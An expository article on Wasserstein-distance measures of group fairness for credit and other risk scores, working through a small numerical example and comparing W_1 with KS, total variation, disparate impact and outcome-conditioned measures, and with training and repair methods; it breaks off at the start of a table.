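# Wasserstein-distance fairness measures and confidence intervals for them

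## Group fairness, score distributions and the Wasserstein distance

A Wasserstein fairness measure quantifies how differently a model scores two groups of people. Lenders, employers and courts use such models to turn information about a person into a score, such as an estimated probability of repaying a loan or a predicted income. The measure is zero only when both groups have the same distribution of scores, so it is positive if one group's scores run lower or spread more widely than the other's. The distance comes from optimal transport, the branch of mathematics that studies the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another. Statisticians were applying it to fairness by 2018. In *findr*, Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook (2026) train a credit-risk model under a penalty that grows with the Wasserstein distance between two groups' scores.

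### Scores, groups and demographic parity

Each person has a real-valued score and a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex or ethnicity that decisions should not depend on. People with the same value of the attribute form a group.

Group fairness compares whole groups, whereas individual fairness requires that similar people get similar outcomes. Medina-Olivares and colleagues follow a common division of the group criteria into three families. Independence, also called demographic parity, requires that scores or decisions not differ systematically between groups. Separation requires the same among people with the same true outcome, such as those who repaid. Sufficiency requires that a score mean the same thing in every group, so that about 20% of applicants with an estimated default risk of 0.2 go on to default in each. If the groups have different default rates and the model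 predicts imperfectly, the three generally cannot all hold at once. Most work with Wasserstein distances is about demographic parity, but the same distance can also measure separation if one compares only people with the same outcome.

For a yes/no decision, demographic parity requires both groups to have the same approval rate: P(yes | group A) = P(yes | group B). Suppose group A has four people with scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and group B has four people with scores 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. A lender who approves every score above 0.5 approves two people in each group, so the decisions satisfy demographic parity. Parity fails at a cut-off of 0.35, where the lender approves three people from A and two from B, and at 0.85, where the lender approves nobody from A and one person from B.

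A model can thus satisfy parity at one cut-off and violate it at another, and lenders do change their cut-offs. Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, therefore asked for the score itself to be independent of group membership, a criterion they named strong demographic parity. If both groups have the same score distribution, the same share of each group lies above any cut-off. Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, call the same condition demographic parity, which is the usual name when the model's output is a number. Some training methods only require equal average scores because that is easier to optimise. This condition is much weaker, since two groups with the same average can still differ in spread, in their tails, or in how many people pass a particular cut-off.

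Exact equality of two distributions is a demanding requirement for a useful model. Wang and colleagues instead allow a difference up to a set tolerance, which requires a way to measure the difference.

### Moving one group's scores onto the other's

Each group can be pictured as a pile of soil along a line from 0 to 1, with one shovelful per person at that person's score. The 1-Wasserstein distance, W_1, is the smallest average distance the shovelfuls must be carried to turn A's pile into B's, which is why it is also called the earth mover's distance. *Why the 1-Wasserstein distance is the area between the two marginal CDFs* (De Angelis and Gray, 2021) reproduces a note by the mathematician Cédric Villani, who calls the name "Wasserstein" very questionable because Gini and Kantorovich had the distance earlier and an explicit definition is hard to find in Wasserstein's own work.

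With four people in each group, there are 24 ways to pair A's scores with B's, but it isn't necessary to try them all. Sorting both lists and matching lowest with lowest, second-lowest with second-lowest, and so on minimizes the total distance moved. Peyré's textbook *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) proves this with a swapping argument. For example, if a plan sends 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.1, the scores move 0.1 and 0.3, for a total of 0.4. Sending 0.2 to 0.1 and 0.4 to 0.3 instead reduces the total to 0.2.

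The same argument works in general. Let x < x′ in A and y < y′ in B. The signed moves in the crossed plan, x − y′ and x′ − y, have the same sum as those in the uncrossed plan, x − y and x′ − y′, but are further apart. If the cost is convex, meaning that each extra unit of distance adds at least as much cost as the one before, the total cost of the crossed plan is at least as high. Uncrossing therefore never raises the cost, and a plan with no crossings is the sorted plan.

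For any p ≥ 1, the p-th power of the distance is a convex cost. W_p is the p-th root of the smallest average cost over all transport plans. This smallest average, W_p^p, is called the transport cost, and most of the statistical theory is about it. For p = 1, it equals W_p.

The choice of p affects which transport plans are optimal. Suppose scores of 0.1 and 0.2 have to become 0.2 and 0.3. One plan moves each score by 0.1, and another leaves the 0.2 in place and moves the 0.1 to 0.3. The average distance is 0.1 for both, so both are optimal for W_1. The average squared distance is 0.01 for the first plan and 0.02 for the second, so only the first, which matches the scores in sorted order, is optimal for W_2.

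Groups rarely have equal numbers of people, and one-to-one pairing then breaks down. The remedy is to let each person in a group of n carry a share 1/n of the group's mass and to allow a plan to divide that share among several destinations. Such a plan is a coupling: a joint distribution for a pair (X, Y) in which X has the score distribution of A and Y that of B. The general definition is

W_p(A, B) = (min E|X − Y|^p)^(1/p),

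where the minimum runs over all couplings.

### The formula by rank

Sorting carries over to groups of any size through two functions. The distribution function F_A(x) gives the share of group A with a score of x or less. The quantile function Q_A(u) goes the other way: for a rank u between 0 and 1 it returns the lowest score at which F_A reaches u. In the example, Q_A(u) equals 0.2 for ranks up to 0.25, then 0.4 for ranks up to 0.5, and so on. Matching lowest with lowest amounts to matching people of equal rank, so the minimum over all couplings reduces to an integral:

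W_p = (∫₀¹ |Q_A(u) − Q_B(u)|^p du)^(1/p).

W_1 is the average gap across ranks, and W_2 is the root-mean-square gap. Wang and colleagues also use W_∞, the largest gap at any rank. The formula works because scores are single numbers, which can be ranked. Points in a plane have no such order, so the minimisation is harder to solve.

For the eight people above, the calculation fits in a small table.

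| Rank u | Score in A | Score in B | Gap (A − B) | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.01 |

The four absolute gaps add up to 0.3, so their average is W_1 = 0.075. The squared gaps average 0.0075, which is the transport cost for p = 2, and its square root is W_2 ≈ 0.087.

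The same method works for groups of different sizes. Suppose one group has scores 0.4 and 0.8 and the other has 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The person with 0.6 occupies the ranks from one third to two thirds, so the optimal plan matches half of that person's share with 0.4 and half with 0.8. The gap is 0.1 over the lowest and highest thirds of ranks and 0.2 over the middle third, which gives W_1 ≈ 0.133, even though both groups have an average score of 0.6.

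There is a second formula for W_1, which uses the distribution functions directly:

W_1 = ∫ |F_A(x) − F_B(x)| dx.

The two integrals agree because both give the area between the two distribution functions. With scores on the horizontal axis and ranks on the vertical axis, the gap between the quantile functions at rank u is the width of the region between the curves at height u, and the gap between the distribution functions at score x is the region's height at x. The first integral therefore adds up the region in horizontal slices and the second in vertical slices. In the example, the curves differ between scores of 0.1 and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and 0.8 and 0.9. Each piece of the region is 0.1 wide and 0.25 high, so the total area is 3 × 0.025 = 0.075, as before. The height at x is also the difference between the two groups' approval rates at a cut-off of x, which is a good part of the case for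 W_1. The equality with the area holds in general only for p = 1.

### Why the gap in means, W_1 and W_2 differ

The average score is 0.5 in group A and 0.475 in group B, a gap of 0.025, which is a third of W_1. The gap in means is the average of the signed gaps in the table. A is ahead by 0.1 at each of the two lowest ranks and B is ahead by 0.1 at the highest, so one of A's leads cancels B's. W_1 averages the absolute gaps, so the leads do not cancel.

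Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann (2023), in *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores*, who work at the German credit bureau SCHUFA, split the distance into a part that runs against a chosen group and a part that runs in its favour. For group B those parts are 0.05 and 0.025. Their sum is W_1 and their difference is the gap in means. It follows that W_1 can never be smaller than the gap in means, and De Angelis and Gray show that the two are equal when one group scores higher at every rank. Reporting both parts alongside the total seems to me the obvious thing to do, 

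since the total alone does not reveal which group comes off worse.

W_2 exceeds W_1 for a different reason. Squaring gives extra weight to large gaps, so W_2 rises when the same total disparity falls on fewer people. In the example, three of the four people in each group have a gap of 0.1 and the fourth has none. If the same total were spread evenly, at 0.075 per person, W_2 would also be 0.075. A pure shift spreads the disparity evenly in this way. In *A Central Limit Theorem for L_p transportation cost*, del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes (2018) calculate that two normal distributions with the same spread and means μ apart have W_p = |μ| for every p. In general, W_p stays the same or grows as p rises.

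These differences can change the result of an audit. With a tolerance of 0.08, the example passes on W_1 but fails on W_2. The tolerance also depends on the scale of the score, because W_p has the same units. If the lender multiplies every score by 1,000, W_1 becomes 75 points.

### From a sample to the whole group

So far we have treated the eight people as the whole of both groups. An auditor usually has only a sample and wants to know about the population, meaning everyone the model will score. The natural estimate, called the plug-in estimate, is the Wasserstein distance between the two samples, computed as if they were the whole groups. If the eight people are a sample, 0.075 is a plug-in estimate, and the true distance may be much smaller or larger. It may even be zero, because two samples from the same distribution almost never match exactly, so the plug-in estimate is almost always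 positive even under exact parity.

A confidence interval is a range that an analyst computes from the sample to express this uncertainty. Its coverage is the probability that the procedure yields an interval containing the true value. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that coverage is a property of the procedure over many uses, not of any single interval. If an auditor reports a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.13, the true distance either lies in it or does not. The "95%" means that, over many uses in which the assumptions hold, including random sampling, 95% of such intervals contain the true value.

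The textbook confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error. *Distributional Limit Theory for Optimal Transport* (del Barrio, González-Sanz and colleagues, 2025) shows that for transport costs this interval requires conditions on the two score distributions, and that the case of exact parity behaves differently.

A statistical test rejects a hypothesis about the population if the data would be unusual were the hypothesis true. The analyst fixes a cut-off in advance, commonly 5%, and in a valid test the probability of rejecting a true hypothesis (the error rate) is at most this cut-off. The P value is the probability of getting data at least as far from the hypothesis as those observed, if the hypothesis and all the other assumptions hold. A 95% confidence interval typically consists of the values that a 5% test would not reject.

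Becker and colleagues tested the null hypothesis of exact parity between men and women for a logistic regression on a dataset of 1,000 German borrowers, using a version of W_1 that measures distance in ranks. Among the good credit risks, the distance was 0.083, with a P value of 0.04. Among the bad risks, the distance was larger, at 0.092, but the P value was 0.09, probably because the dataset has fewer bad risks. A P value of 0.09 does not show that the model treats male and female bad risks alike, because the sample may be too small to detect a difference.

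Del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes reversed the null hypothesis. They assume that the distance is at least some threshold, chosen by the practitioner, and look for evidence that it is smaller. The test therefore limits the probability of declaring two groups close when they are not, which is the error an auditor has most reason to fear.

Relying on a figure like 0.075 requires knowing whether a Wasserstein distance is the right measure of unfairness and how certain its value is when estimated from a sample.

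## The case for and against measuring unfairness by a Wasserstein distance

People who build a scoring model often do not know what cut-off its users will apply. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, who work at the American lender Discover Financial Services, explain in *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020) that lenders usually assess a credit score for fairness before anyone has chosen a cut-off. Becker and colleagues point to COMPAS, a score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, which one organisation built to support the decisions of others. Some scores are used without any cut-off, as when a lender sets the interest rate by risk. In these cases an auditor has no approval rates to compare and needs a measure of the whole score distribution.

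### The average gap over all cut-offs

Jiang and colleagues measure departures from strong demographic parity by taking the gap in approval rates at every cut-off between 0 and 1 and averaging, with each cut-off counting equally. They prove that this average is W_1. The proof starts from W_1 as the area between the two distribution functions, whose height at a cut-off τ is the gap in approval rates there. For scores between 0 and 1, the range of cut-offs has length 1, so the area is also an average:

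W_1 = E|P(S_A > τ) − P(S_B > τ)|, with τ uniform between 0 and 1.

In the eight-person example, the average gap is therefore 7.5 percentage points.

W_1 also measures how many decisions must change to make one group's score distribution match another's. Moving a person's score from s to t changes the decision only when the cut-off lies between s and t, which happens with probability |s − t| if the cut-off is uniformly random. The expected share of changed decisions is therefore the average distance the scores move. Matching A's scores to B's distribution would change at least 7.5% of the decisions about A on average over cut-offs, and optimal transport achieves this minimum. Several of the methods in the next section adjust scores by optimal transport for this reason.

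Jiang and colleagues also tested a repair that adds a constant to every score in a group, chosen to bring approval rates together at a cut-off of 0.5. On a bank marketing dataset with five age groups, the gap at 0.5 (each group's difference from the overall rate, summed over groups) fell from 0.135 to 0.018, but the same gap averaged over 100 evenly spaced cut-offs rose from 0.134 to 0.367. On the Adult dataset, which records the incomes of about 49,000 Americans, the gap at 0.5 fell from 0.413 to 0.327 and the average rose from 0.426 to 0.551. Both figures fell on the other two datasets, so the repair doesn't always widen the gap at other cut-offs, but a developer who checks only 0.5 would not know whether it had.

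### How far apart the scores are

Two older distances also compare whole distributions. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest gap between the two groups' distribution functions, or equivalently the largest gap in approval rates at any cut-off. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the shares of the two groups whose scores fall in the same set, however irregular that set is.

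Suppose that everyone in A scores 0.50 and everyone in B scores 0.51. A cut-off of 0.505 separates the groups completely, so both distances equal 1, their maximum. They also equal 1 if everyone in B scores 0.90. W_1 is 0.01 in the first case and 0.40 in the second. Miroshnikov and colleagues consider this sensitivity to the size of the gap essential when the score is a quantity such as predicted income, because a measure of income inequality should shrink to zero as two incomes converge.

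They also want small changes in the data to have small effects on the measure. In the eight-person example, the total variation distance is 0.75, because the groups share only the score 0.6. If B's 0.6 were 0.6001, the total variation distance would rise to 1, while W_1 would rise by 0.000025. Jiang and colleagues chose W_1 partly because two samples of real-valued scores rarely share any values.

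This insensitivity to tiny shifts can hide a large approval gap. A lender with a cut-off of 0.505 approves all of B and none of A, although W_1 is only 0.01. Miroshnikov and colleagues acknowledge that a small Wasserstein distance does not in general limit the approval gap of an ordinary yes/no rule. Anyone who needs a guarantee at every cut-off is better off with the KS distance, and I see no good argument for W_1 in that case.

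W_1 limits the gap between two groups in any outcome that changes gradually with the score. By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, W_1 is the largest possible difference between the groups' averages of ψ(score), where ψ is any function whose slope stays between −1 and 1. Suppose a lender lowers the interest rate by at most 0.05 percentage points for each 0.01 increase in score, a slope of at most 5 in absolute value. If W_1 = 0.075, the two groups' average rates differ by at most 5 × 0.075 = 0.375 percentage points.

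In *Metrizing Fairness*, Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn place W_1 in a family of unfairness measures called integral probability metrics. Each is the largest difference between the groups' averages of ψ(score) over a chosen set of functions ψ. Functions that step from 0 to 1 at a cut-off give the KS distance, functions with slopes between -1 and 1 give W_1, and functions that equal 1 on any set of scores and 0 elsewhere give total variation. Rychener et al. interpret ψ as a utility function, which describes how much a person gains from each score. They imagine someone judging the model before birth, without knowing their own group, characteristics or preferences. The metric is at most ε exactly when the two groups' expected utilities differ by at most ε for every utility function in the set.

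All these metrics are zero only under exact parity, but they can rank imperfect models differently. Rychener and colleagues see no objective reason to prefer the KS distance, and their argument gives W_1 no special status either. They favour the squared difference between distribution functions and a kernel-based metric, the maximum mean discrepancy, because both allow unbiased gradient estimates from small batches of training data. They say the choice of metric depends on how a score affects people. The effect is a step function for an applicant who cares only about getting the loan, and gradual for a borrower whose interest rate depends on the score.

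### Approval ratios and the 0.8 benchmark

American employment law has long compared groups by the ratio of their selection rates. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, trace the idea of disparate impact to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, in which the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that selected workers by intelligence tests and high school diplomas. Both correlated strongly with race, and the Court did not require the company to have used race explicitly. The disparate impact ratio is

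P(yes | minority) / P(yes | majority),

and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission advocates a benchmark of 0.8. According to *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020), California's Fair Employment Practice Commission introduced this four-fifths rule in 1971. The benchmark does not settle a case. The Supreme Court has resisted a "rigid mathematical formula", and an employer can defend a disparity by showing business necessity.

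In the eight-person example, a cut-off of 0.35 approves 50% of B and 75% of A, a ratio of 0.67. At a cut-off of 0.5, the ratio is 1. The ratio is most informative when few people succeed. If a firm hires 2% of men and 1% of women, the one-percentage-point gap adds almost nothing to W_1, yet the firm hires women at half the rate of men. A model can therefore have a tiny W_1 and still fail the four-fifths rule at the high cut-offs that selective employers use.

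### Predicting the group

Feldman and colleagues also asked whether an auditor could certify a dataset without seeing the decision rule. They reasoned that if nobody can predict a person's group from the data, no rule that uses only those data can treat the groups very differently. They measured predictability by the balanced error rate, the average of the error rates in the two groups, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

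The 0.8 benchmark can be linked to the balanced error rate by guessing "majority" for everyone approved and "minority" for everyone refused. If the minority's approval rate is β and the majority's is π, the guess is wrong for a share β of the minority and a share 1 − π of the majority, so the balanced error rate is (1 + β − π)/2. If β/π is 0.8 or less, then π ≥ 1.25β, so the balanced error rate is at most 1/2 − β/8. With β = 0.5 and π = 0.75, as in the example, the error rate is 0.375, below the limit of 0.4375. If the minority's approval rate is only 4%, the limit is 0.495, which is very hard to distinguish from coin tossing's 0.5 in a modest sample.

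del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, connect prediction to total variation. Suppose someone guesses A for scores in a set E and B for all others. The balanced error rate is ½[1 − (P(E | A) − P(E | B))]. The best set E makes the difference in the inner brackets as large as possible, which is the total variation distance d_TV, so

lowest balanced error rate = ½(1 − d_TV).

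In the example this is ½(1 − 0.75) = 0.125. A small d_TV also limits how far the approval ratio can fall at any cut-off, which a small W_1 does not. If the minority's approval rate is a, the majority's is at most a + d_TV, so the ratio is at least 1/(1 + d_TV/a). With d_TV = 0.1, any rule that approves at least 40% of the minority meets the 0.8 benchmark.

Del Barrio and colleagues describe total variation as the natural distance for fairness, and say that earlier work promoted the Wasserstein distance because total variation is hard to compute. They were considering data with many input variables. For a single score, total variation is hard to estimate, because two samples with no values in common have a total variation distance of 1 however similar the populations are.

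A practical alternative is the classifier two-sample test, which trains a classifier to predict the group and tests whether it beats chance. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) replaces the classifier's accuracy with its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than chance, even when the groups differ in size.

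When applied only to scores, the test may add little to a Wasserstein distance. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) compares the measures on income data, averaging over 100 random samples. The AUC was 0.709 for Asian versus "Other" people, 0.675 for White versus "Other" people, and 0.628 for "Other" versus Black people. The Wasserstein distances were 0.256, 0.209 and 0.143, which rank the three pairs in the same order.

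The test's main advantage is that it can use more than the score. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, trains a classifier to identify a person's group from the contribution each input makes to their score. A model might favour a group through one input and penalise it through another, so that the effects cancel and the score distributions match. Every distance between those distributions would then be zero, but the classifier could still identify the group. In the income data, the AUC for Asian and "Other" people rose from 0.709 with scores to 0.794 with these contributions. The difference isn't necessarily unfair, because the groups may have different characteristics.

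### The scale of the score

Because W_1 has the same units as the score, Becker and colleagues divide it by the length of the score range. This does not correct for transformations that stretch some parts of the range more than others. For example, logistic regression calculates log-odds and converts them to a probability. Both scores rank people identically and support the same decisions, but they give different distances. A developer could hide a disparity by compressing the range where the groups differ and stretching it where they agree. Squaring every score in the example reduces W_1 from 0.075 to 0.0675 without changing anyone's rank.

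Their standardised measure replaces each score with its rank in the whole population and then takes W_1 between the two groups, which gives W_1(F(S_A), F(S_B)), where F is the distribution function of everyone's scores. This equals the average gap between the groups' approval rates when the cut-off is the score of a randomly chosen person, so cut-offs near many people's scores get more weight. In the example the measure is about 0.094, and squaring the scores does not change it.

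Ranking the scores discards the sensitivity to distance that attracted Miroshnikov and colleagues. If the groups are of equal size and everyone in group A scores 0.50, the standardised measure is 0.5 whether everyone in group B scores 0.51 or 0.90. Miroshnikov and colleagues want a measure that changes when the scores are rescaled, whereas Becker and colleagues want one that doesn't. Both positions are reasonable, depending on the score. Doubling a predicted income doubles a difference in money, but a credit score used only to rank applicants has no meaningful scale.

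Standardising the scores can reverse a finding. Becker and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the Adult data to predict whether a person earns over $50,000. Among people who did, the distance between men's and women's scores fell from 0.161 to 0.107 after standardisation. Among people who did not, it rose from 0.118 to 0.164. Most scores in this dataset are low, so standardisation gives more weight to low cut-offs.

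### Which group gains

The signed split from the previous section, which shows how much of the distance favours each group, resembles an earlier split by Miroshnikov and colleagues. They prove that each part equals the approval gap added up over the cut-offs that favour that group. In the example, A's part of 0.05 comes from cut-offs between 0.1 and 0.2 and between 0.3 and 0.4, and B's part of 0.025 comes from cut-offs between 0.8 and 0.9. A lender with a low cut-off may therefore favour A, while one with a high cut-off may favour B.

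The total distance alone can mislead because it doesn't show which group is at a disadvantage. When Becker and colleagues removed sex from the inputs of their German credit model, the standardised distance between men and women among good risks fell from 0.083 to 0.048. Of that distance, 99% was to women's disadvantage before the change, and 93% was to their advantage afterwards. The P value for the second distance was 0.32, so the apparent reversal may be due to chance.

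Miroshnikov and colleagues apply the same split to each input by comparing the groups' distributions of that input's contribution to the score. A lender can then look for the inputs behind a disparity. This matters in American consumer lending, where the authors say the law rules out methods that use protected attributes in training or prediction.

### Cut-offs that nobody uses

W_1 gives a cut-off of 0.05 as much weight as one of 0.5, even though lenders may never use 0.05. In the example, a lender whose cut-off stays between 0.4 and 0.6 has no approval gap, while one whose cut-off stays between 0.3 and 0.4 has a gap of 0.25. The average of 0.075 overstates the first lender's gap and understates the second's.

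Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri (2026), in *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression*, require parity only above a threshold α. The groups' distribution functions must agree at every score from α upwards, and in the stricter version a fixed share p of each group must score at or below α. Their examples are a hospital that monitors only its highest-risk patients and an agency that gives subsidised housing to the applicants at the top of a list. Differences among people far below the threshold don't affect who is monitored or housed.

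Restricting the requirement also reduces accuracy less. Le Nhat and colleagues tested it on law students' grades, crime rates in American communities and Californian house prices. Lowering α, which extended parity to more of the distribution, raised prediction error and reduced the overall KS distance. They use optimal transport to adjust the scores, but they measure the remaining unfairness by the largest gap above α, so their measure is a tail version of KS. A tail version of W_1 would add up the gaps above α. With α = 0.4 in the example, the largest gap is 0.25 and the sum is 0.025.

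Tail parity requires knowing the threshold in advance, and the designers of a general-purpose score often don't. If the agency later lowers its threshold below α, parity may not hold there. In a simulation by Le Nhat and colleagues, the adjustment also left a gap in one group's scores just below α and a cluster of the other group's scores just above it.

### True outcomes

The most serious objection applies to demographic parity itself. Suppose that three of the four people in A repay their loans and only one of the four in B does. A perfect model would give a score of 1 to everyone who repays and 0 to everyone who defaults, so W_1 between the groups would be 0.5. An auditor who looked only at W_1 would prefer a less accurate model whose scores were more equal across the groups.

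The usual remedy is to measure separation instead, by calculating W_1 once for people who repaid and once for people who defaulted. If both distances are zero, as they are for the perfect model, the score satisfies equalized odds, the usual name for separation when the outcome is yes or no. Miroshnikov and colleagues combine the distances into a weighted sum, and Becker and colleagues report them separately.

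Conditioning on the outcome can also reveal differences that the overall distance misses. In the eight-person example, suppose that the people in A with scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 repaid, and that in B only the person with 0.9 did. W_1 is then 0.3 among those who repaid and 0.2 among those who defaulted. Both are much larger than the overall 0.075, and in both cases B has the higher average score. With a cut-off of 0.5, the lender refuses a person in A who would have repaid and approves one in B who defaults.

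ROC-based measures use outcomes too. A ROC curve plots the share of good risks approved against the share of bad risks approved as the cut-off varies, and the ROC difference is the average gap between the two groups' curves. It shows whether the score separates good risks from bad equally well in each group. A model could give both groups identical score distributions but order one group at random, which would harm its creditworthy members. The overall W_1 would be zero, but the ROC difference would be large.

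The ROC difference can also miss unfairness, because the same point on two groups' curves may correspond to different cut-offs. In the example, everyone who repaid ranks above everyone who defaulted in their own group, so both curves are perfect and the ROC difference is zero, but a common cut-off still produces different error rates for the two groups. Becker and colleagues prove that the ROC difference is zero whenever the distances within both outcomes are zero, but the converse fails.

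In their analysis of 7,214 COMPAS scores, the ROC difference between African-American and Caucasian defendants was 0.016 (P = 0.31), but the standardised distances within the two outcomes were 0.161 and 0.154 (both P < 0.01). Both distances were entirely to the disadvantage of African-American defendants.

Measures that condition on outcomes need outcomes that are available and trustworthy. Lenders do not learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid, and splitting a small group by outcome leaves even fewer people to compare. Recorded outcomes may also be biased, as in Rychener and colleagues' example of college grades used as a stand-in for intellectual potential. If potential has the same distribution in both groups but grades do not, requiring parity can make predictions of potential more accurate, while conditioning on grades would compare people with the same grades rather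 than the same potential. The choice between the overall and the conditional distance depends largely on whether the auditor trusts the recorded outcomes.

### What a decision-maker learns from each measure

The values below are for the eight people, with the outcomes just described.

| Measure | Value | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact ratio | 0.67 at a cut-off of 0.35 | B's chance of approval relative to A's at a known cut-off |
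| KS distance | 0.25 | The largest approval gap at any cut-off |
| Total variation | 0.75 | How well someone could guess the group from the score |
| Classifier two-sample test | Too few people | Whether richer data than the score reveal the group |
| W_1 | 0.075 | The average approval gap when the cut-off is unknown, and a limit on gaps in gradual outcomes such as interest rates |
| Signed parts of W_1 | 0.05 and 0.025 | How much of the gap favours each group |
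| Standardised W_1 | 0.094 | A gap that is comparable between differently scaled scores |
| Largest gap above 0.4 | 0.25 | The disparity among the highest scorers only |
| W_1 within outcomes | 0.3 (repaid), 0.2 (defaulted) | Whether people with the same outcome get similar scores |
| ROC difference | 0 | Whether the score sorts both groups equally well |

The KS distance, W_1, its signed parts and the tail gap can all be computed from one curve, the difference in approval rates plotted against the cut-off. If an auditor publishes that curve, a lender can also read off the gap at its own cut-off.

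## How learning methods enforce a small Wasserstein distance between groups

A developer can bring groups' score distributions together by changing the training data, by penalising disparity during training, or by adjusting the scores of a finished model. In each case the groups need a common distribution to move to, and the usual choice is their barycenter. For groups with distributions μ_s and weights w_s that add up to 1, the barycenter is the distribution ν that minimises

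Σ_s w_s W_2²(μ_s, ν).

When scores are single numbers, the barycenter's quantile function is the weighted average of the groups' quantile functions, because at each rank the weighted average of the groups' values has the smallest weighted sum of squared distances to them. With equal weights, the barycenter of the eight-person example has the scores 0.15, 0.35, 0.6 and 0.85.

### Repairing the data

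Data repair changes the inputs, such as income and years in a job, before any model uses them. Del Barrio and colleagues follow Feldman and colleagues in moving every group's inputs to one common distribution. They argue for using the barycenter as that distribution because it makes the groups alike without changing the data too much.

The developer splits the records by group and computes the barycenter of the groups' input distributions. An optimal transport plan moves each group's records to the barycenter, and the developer trains an ordinary model on the moved records. Suppose income is the only input. Three people in one group earn $20,000, $30,000 and $40,000, and three in the other earn $40,000, $50,000 and $60,000. If the barycenter weights the groups equally, both groups end up with $30,000, $40,000 and $50,000. Since the moved records have the same distribution in every group,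 any model that uses only those records satisfies demographic parity at every cut-off. The developer must move new applicants' records in the same way, which requires knowing their group.

The barycenter weights determine how far each group's distribution moves. *Optimal Transport for Fairness* (2024) considers the path of intermediate distributions between two groups and picks the halfway point, where both groups have the same expected squared movement. Weighting by group size reduces the total movement, but the smaller group then moves further. For any weights, the barycenter is unique if the groups' distributions have densities, a condition that *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data* (2025) gives for its own repair.

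Repair is harder with several inputs, because records with several values have no natural ranking. Repairing each input separately can leave the groups with different combinations of values. If high earners have large debts in one group and small debts in the other, matching incomes and debts separately still leaves the groups with different ratios of debt to income. Repair also removes group differences that a particular model would never have used.

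FairWASP, a current pre-processing method covered in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), gives each record a whole-number weight and leaves the record itself unchanged. It chooses the weights so that the reweighted dataset satisfies a demographic parity constraint and stays as close as possible to the original in Wasserstein distance. This distance is between the two datasets, not between groups.

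### Penalising the distance during training

Jiang and colleagues leave the data alone and add a W_1 penalty to logistic regression. Their training objective is

α × (prediction loss) + (1 − α) × β × Σ_a W_1(scores of group a, barycenter),

where α and β set the balance between accuracy and parity. Every group counts equally in the sum, whatever its size.

Training starts from an ordinary logistic regression. The algorithm computes a barycenter of the groups' scores, sorts each group's scores and matches them by rank to the barycenter's, which serve as targets. For a score s with target t, the penalty |s − t| has a slope of 1 if the score is too high and −1 if it is too low, so it pushes distant and nearby scores equally hard. The prediction loss pulls each score toward the person's recorded outcome. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters slightly in the combined direction, matches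 the new scores and repeats, for up to 80,000 steps. It can also update the barycenter during training, but in the experiments Jiang and colleagues computed it only once, from the starting model.

On the Adult data, with four groups defined by race and sex, the approval gap, averaged over cut-offs and summed over pairs of groups, fell from 0.806 to 0.044. The error rate at a cut-off of 0.5 rose from 0.142 to 0.199. On data about crime in American communities, the same sum fell from 7.649 to 0.039, but the error rate rose from 0.116 to 0.313. This is a poor result, because only the 30% of communities with the most crime count as high-crime, so a model that labelled every community low-crime would have an error rate of about 0.3. But Jiang and colleagues chose their settings for the lowest disparity, and stopping training early gives a milder trade-off.

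*Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (Zhao, 2021) applies the penalty inside a neural network, to the features from which the network computes its prediction. Using the Kantorovich–Rubinstein form of W_1, an adversary is trained to find the function of limited slope whose averages differ most between the groups, while the network is trained to produce features that keep this difference small. If the W_1 distance between the groups' features is at most ε, the predictor's slope is at most ρ and no density exceeds C, then the KS distance between the groups' predictions is at most 2√(Cρε). This guarantee is weak, since the limit is 0.28 even with C = 2, ρ = 1 and ε = 0.01. On a dataset of law students, the strongest penalty did much better, reducing the KS distance from 0.296 to 0.048 while the overall error rose only from 0.034 to 0.035.

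### Adjusting the scores afterwards

Post-processing changes a trained model's scores but not the model itself. For squared loss, the best possible adjustment has a formula, proved independently in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020) and *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning* (Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet, 2020).

Let f*(x, s) be the expected outcome for a person with characteristics x in group s. Without a fairness requirement, f* is the most accurate predictor under squared loss. Let F_s and Q_s be the distribution and quantile functions of f* within group s, and p_s the group's share of the population. If f* has a density in each group, the most accurate predictor that satisfies exact parity is

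g*(x, s) = Σ_s′ p_s′ Q_s′(F_s(f*(x, s))).

The inner function F_s turns a person's score into a rank within their own group. The formula then takes the score at that rank in every group and averages those scores, weighted by group size.

The proof has three steps. First, the outcome equals f* plus noise with mean zero, so minimising the squared prediction error means staying as close as possible to f*. Second, parity requires predictions in every group to have the same distribution ν, and moving group s from its own distribution to ν adds a mean squared error of at least the W_2² between the two. Matching by rank achieves this minimum. Third, the best ν is the barycenter, which minimises the weighted sum of these W_2² terms.

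The table applies the formula to the eight people. The four scores in each group have no density, but matching by rank still works because the groups are the same size.

| Rank u | Score in A | Score in B | Fair score, equal groups | Fair score, A is 75% of the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
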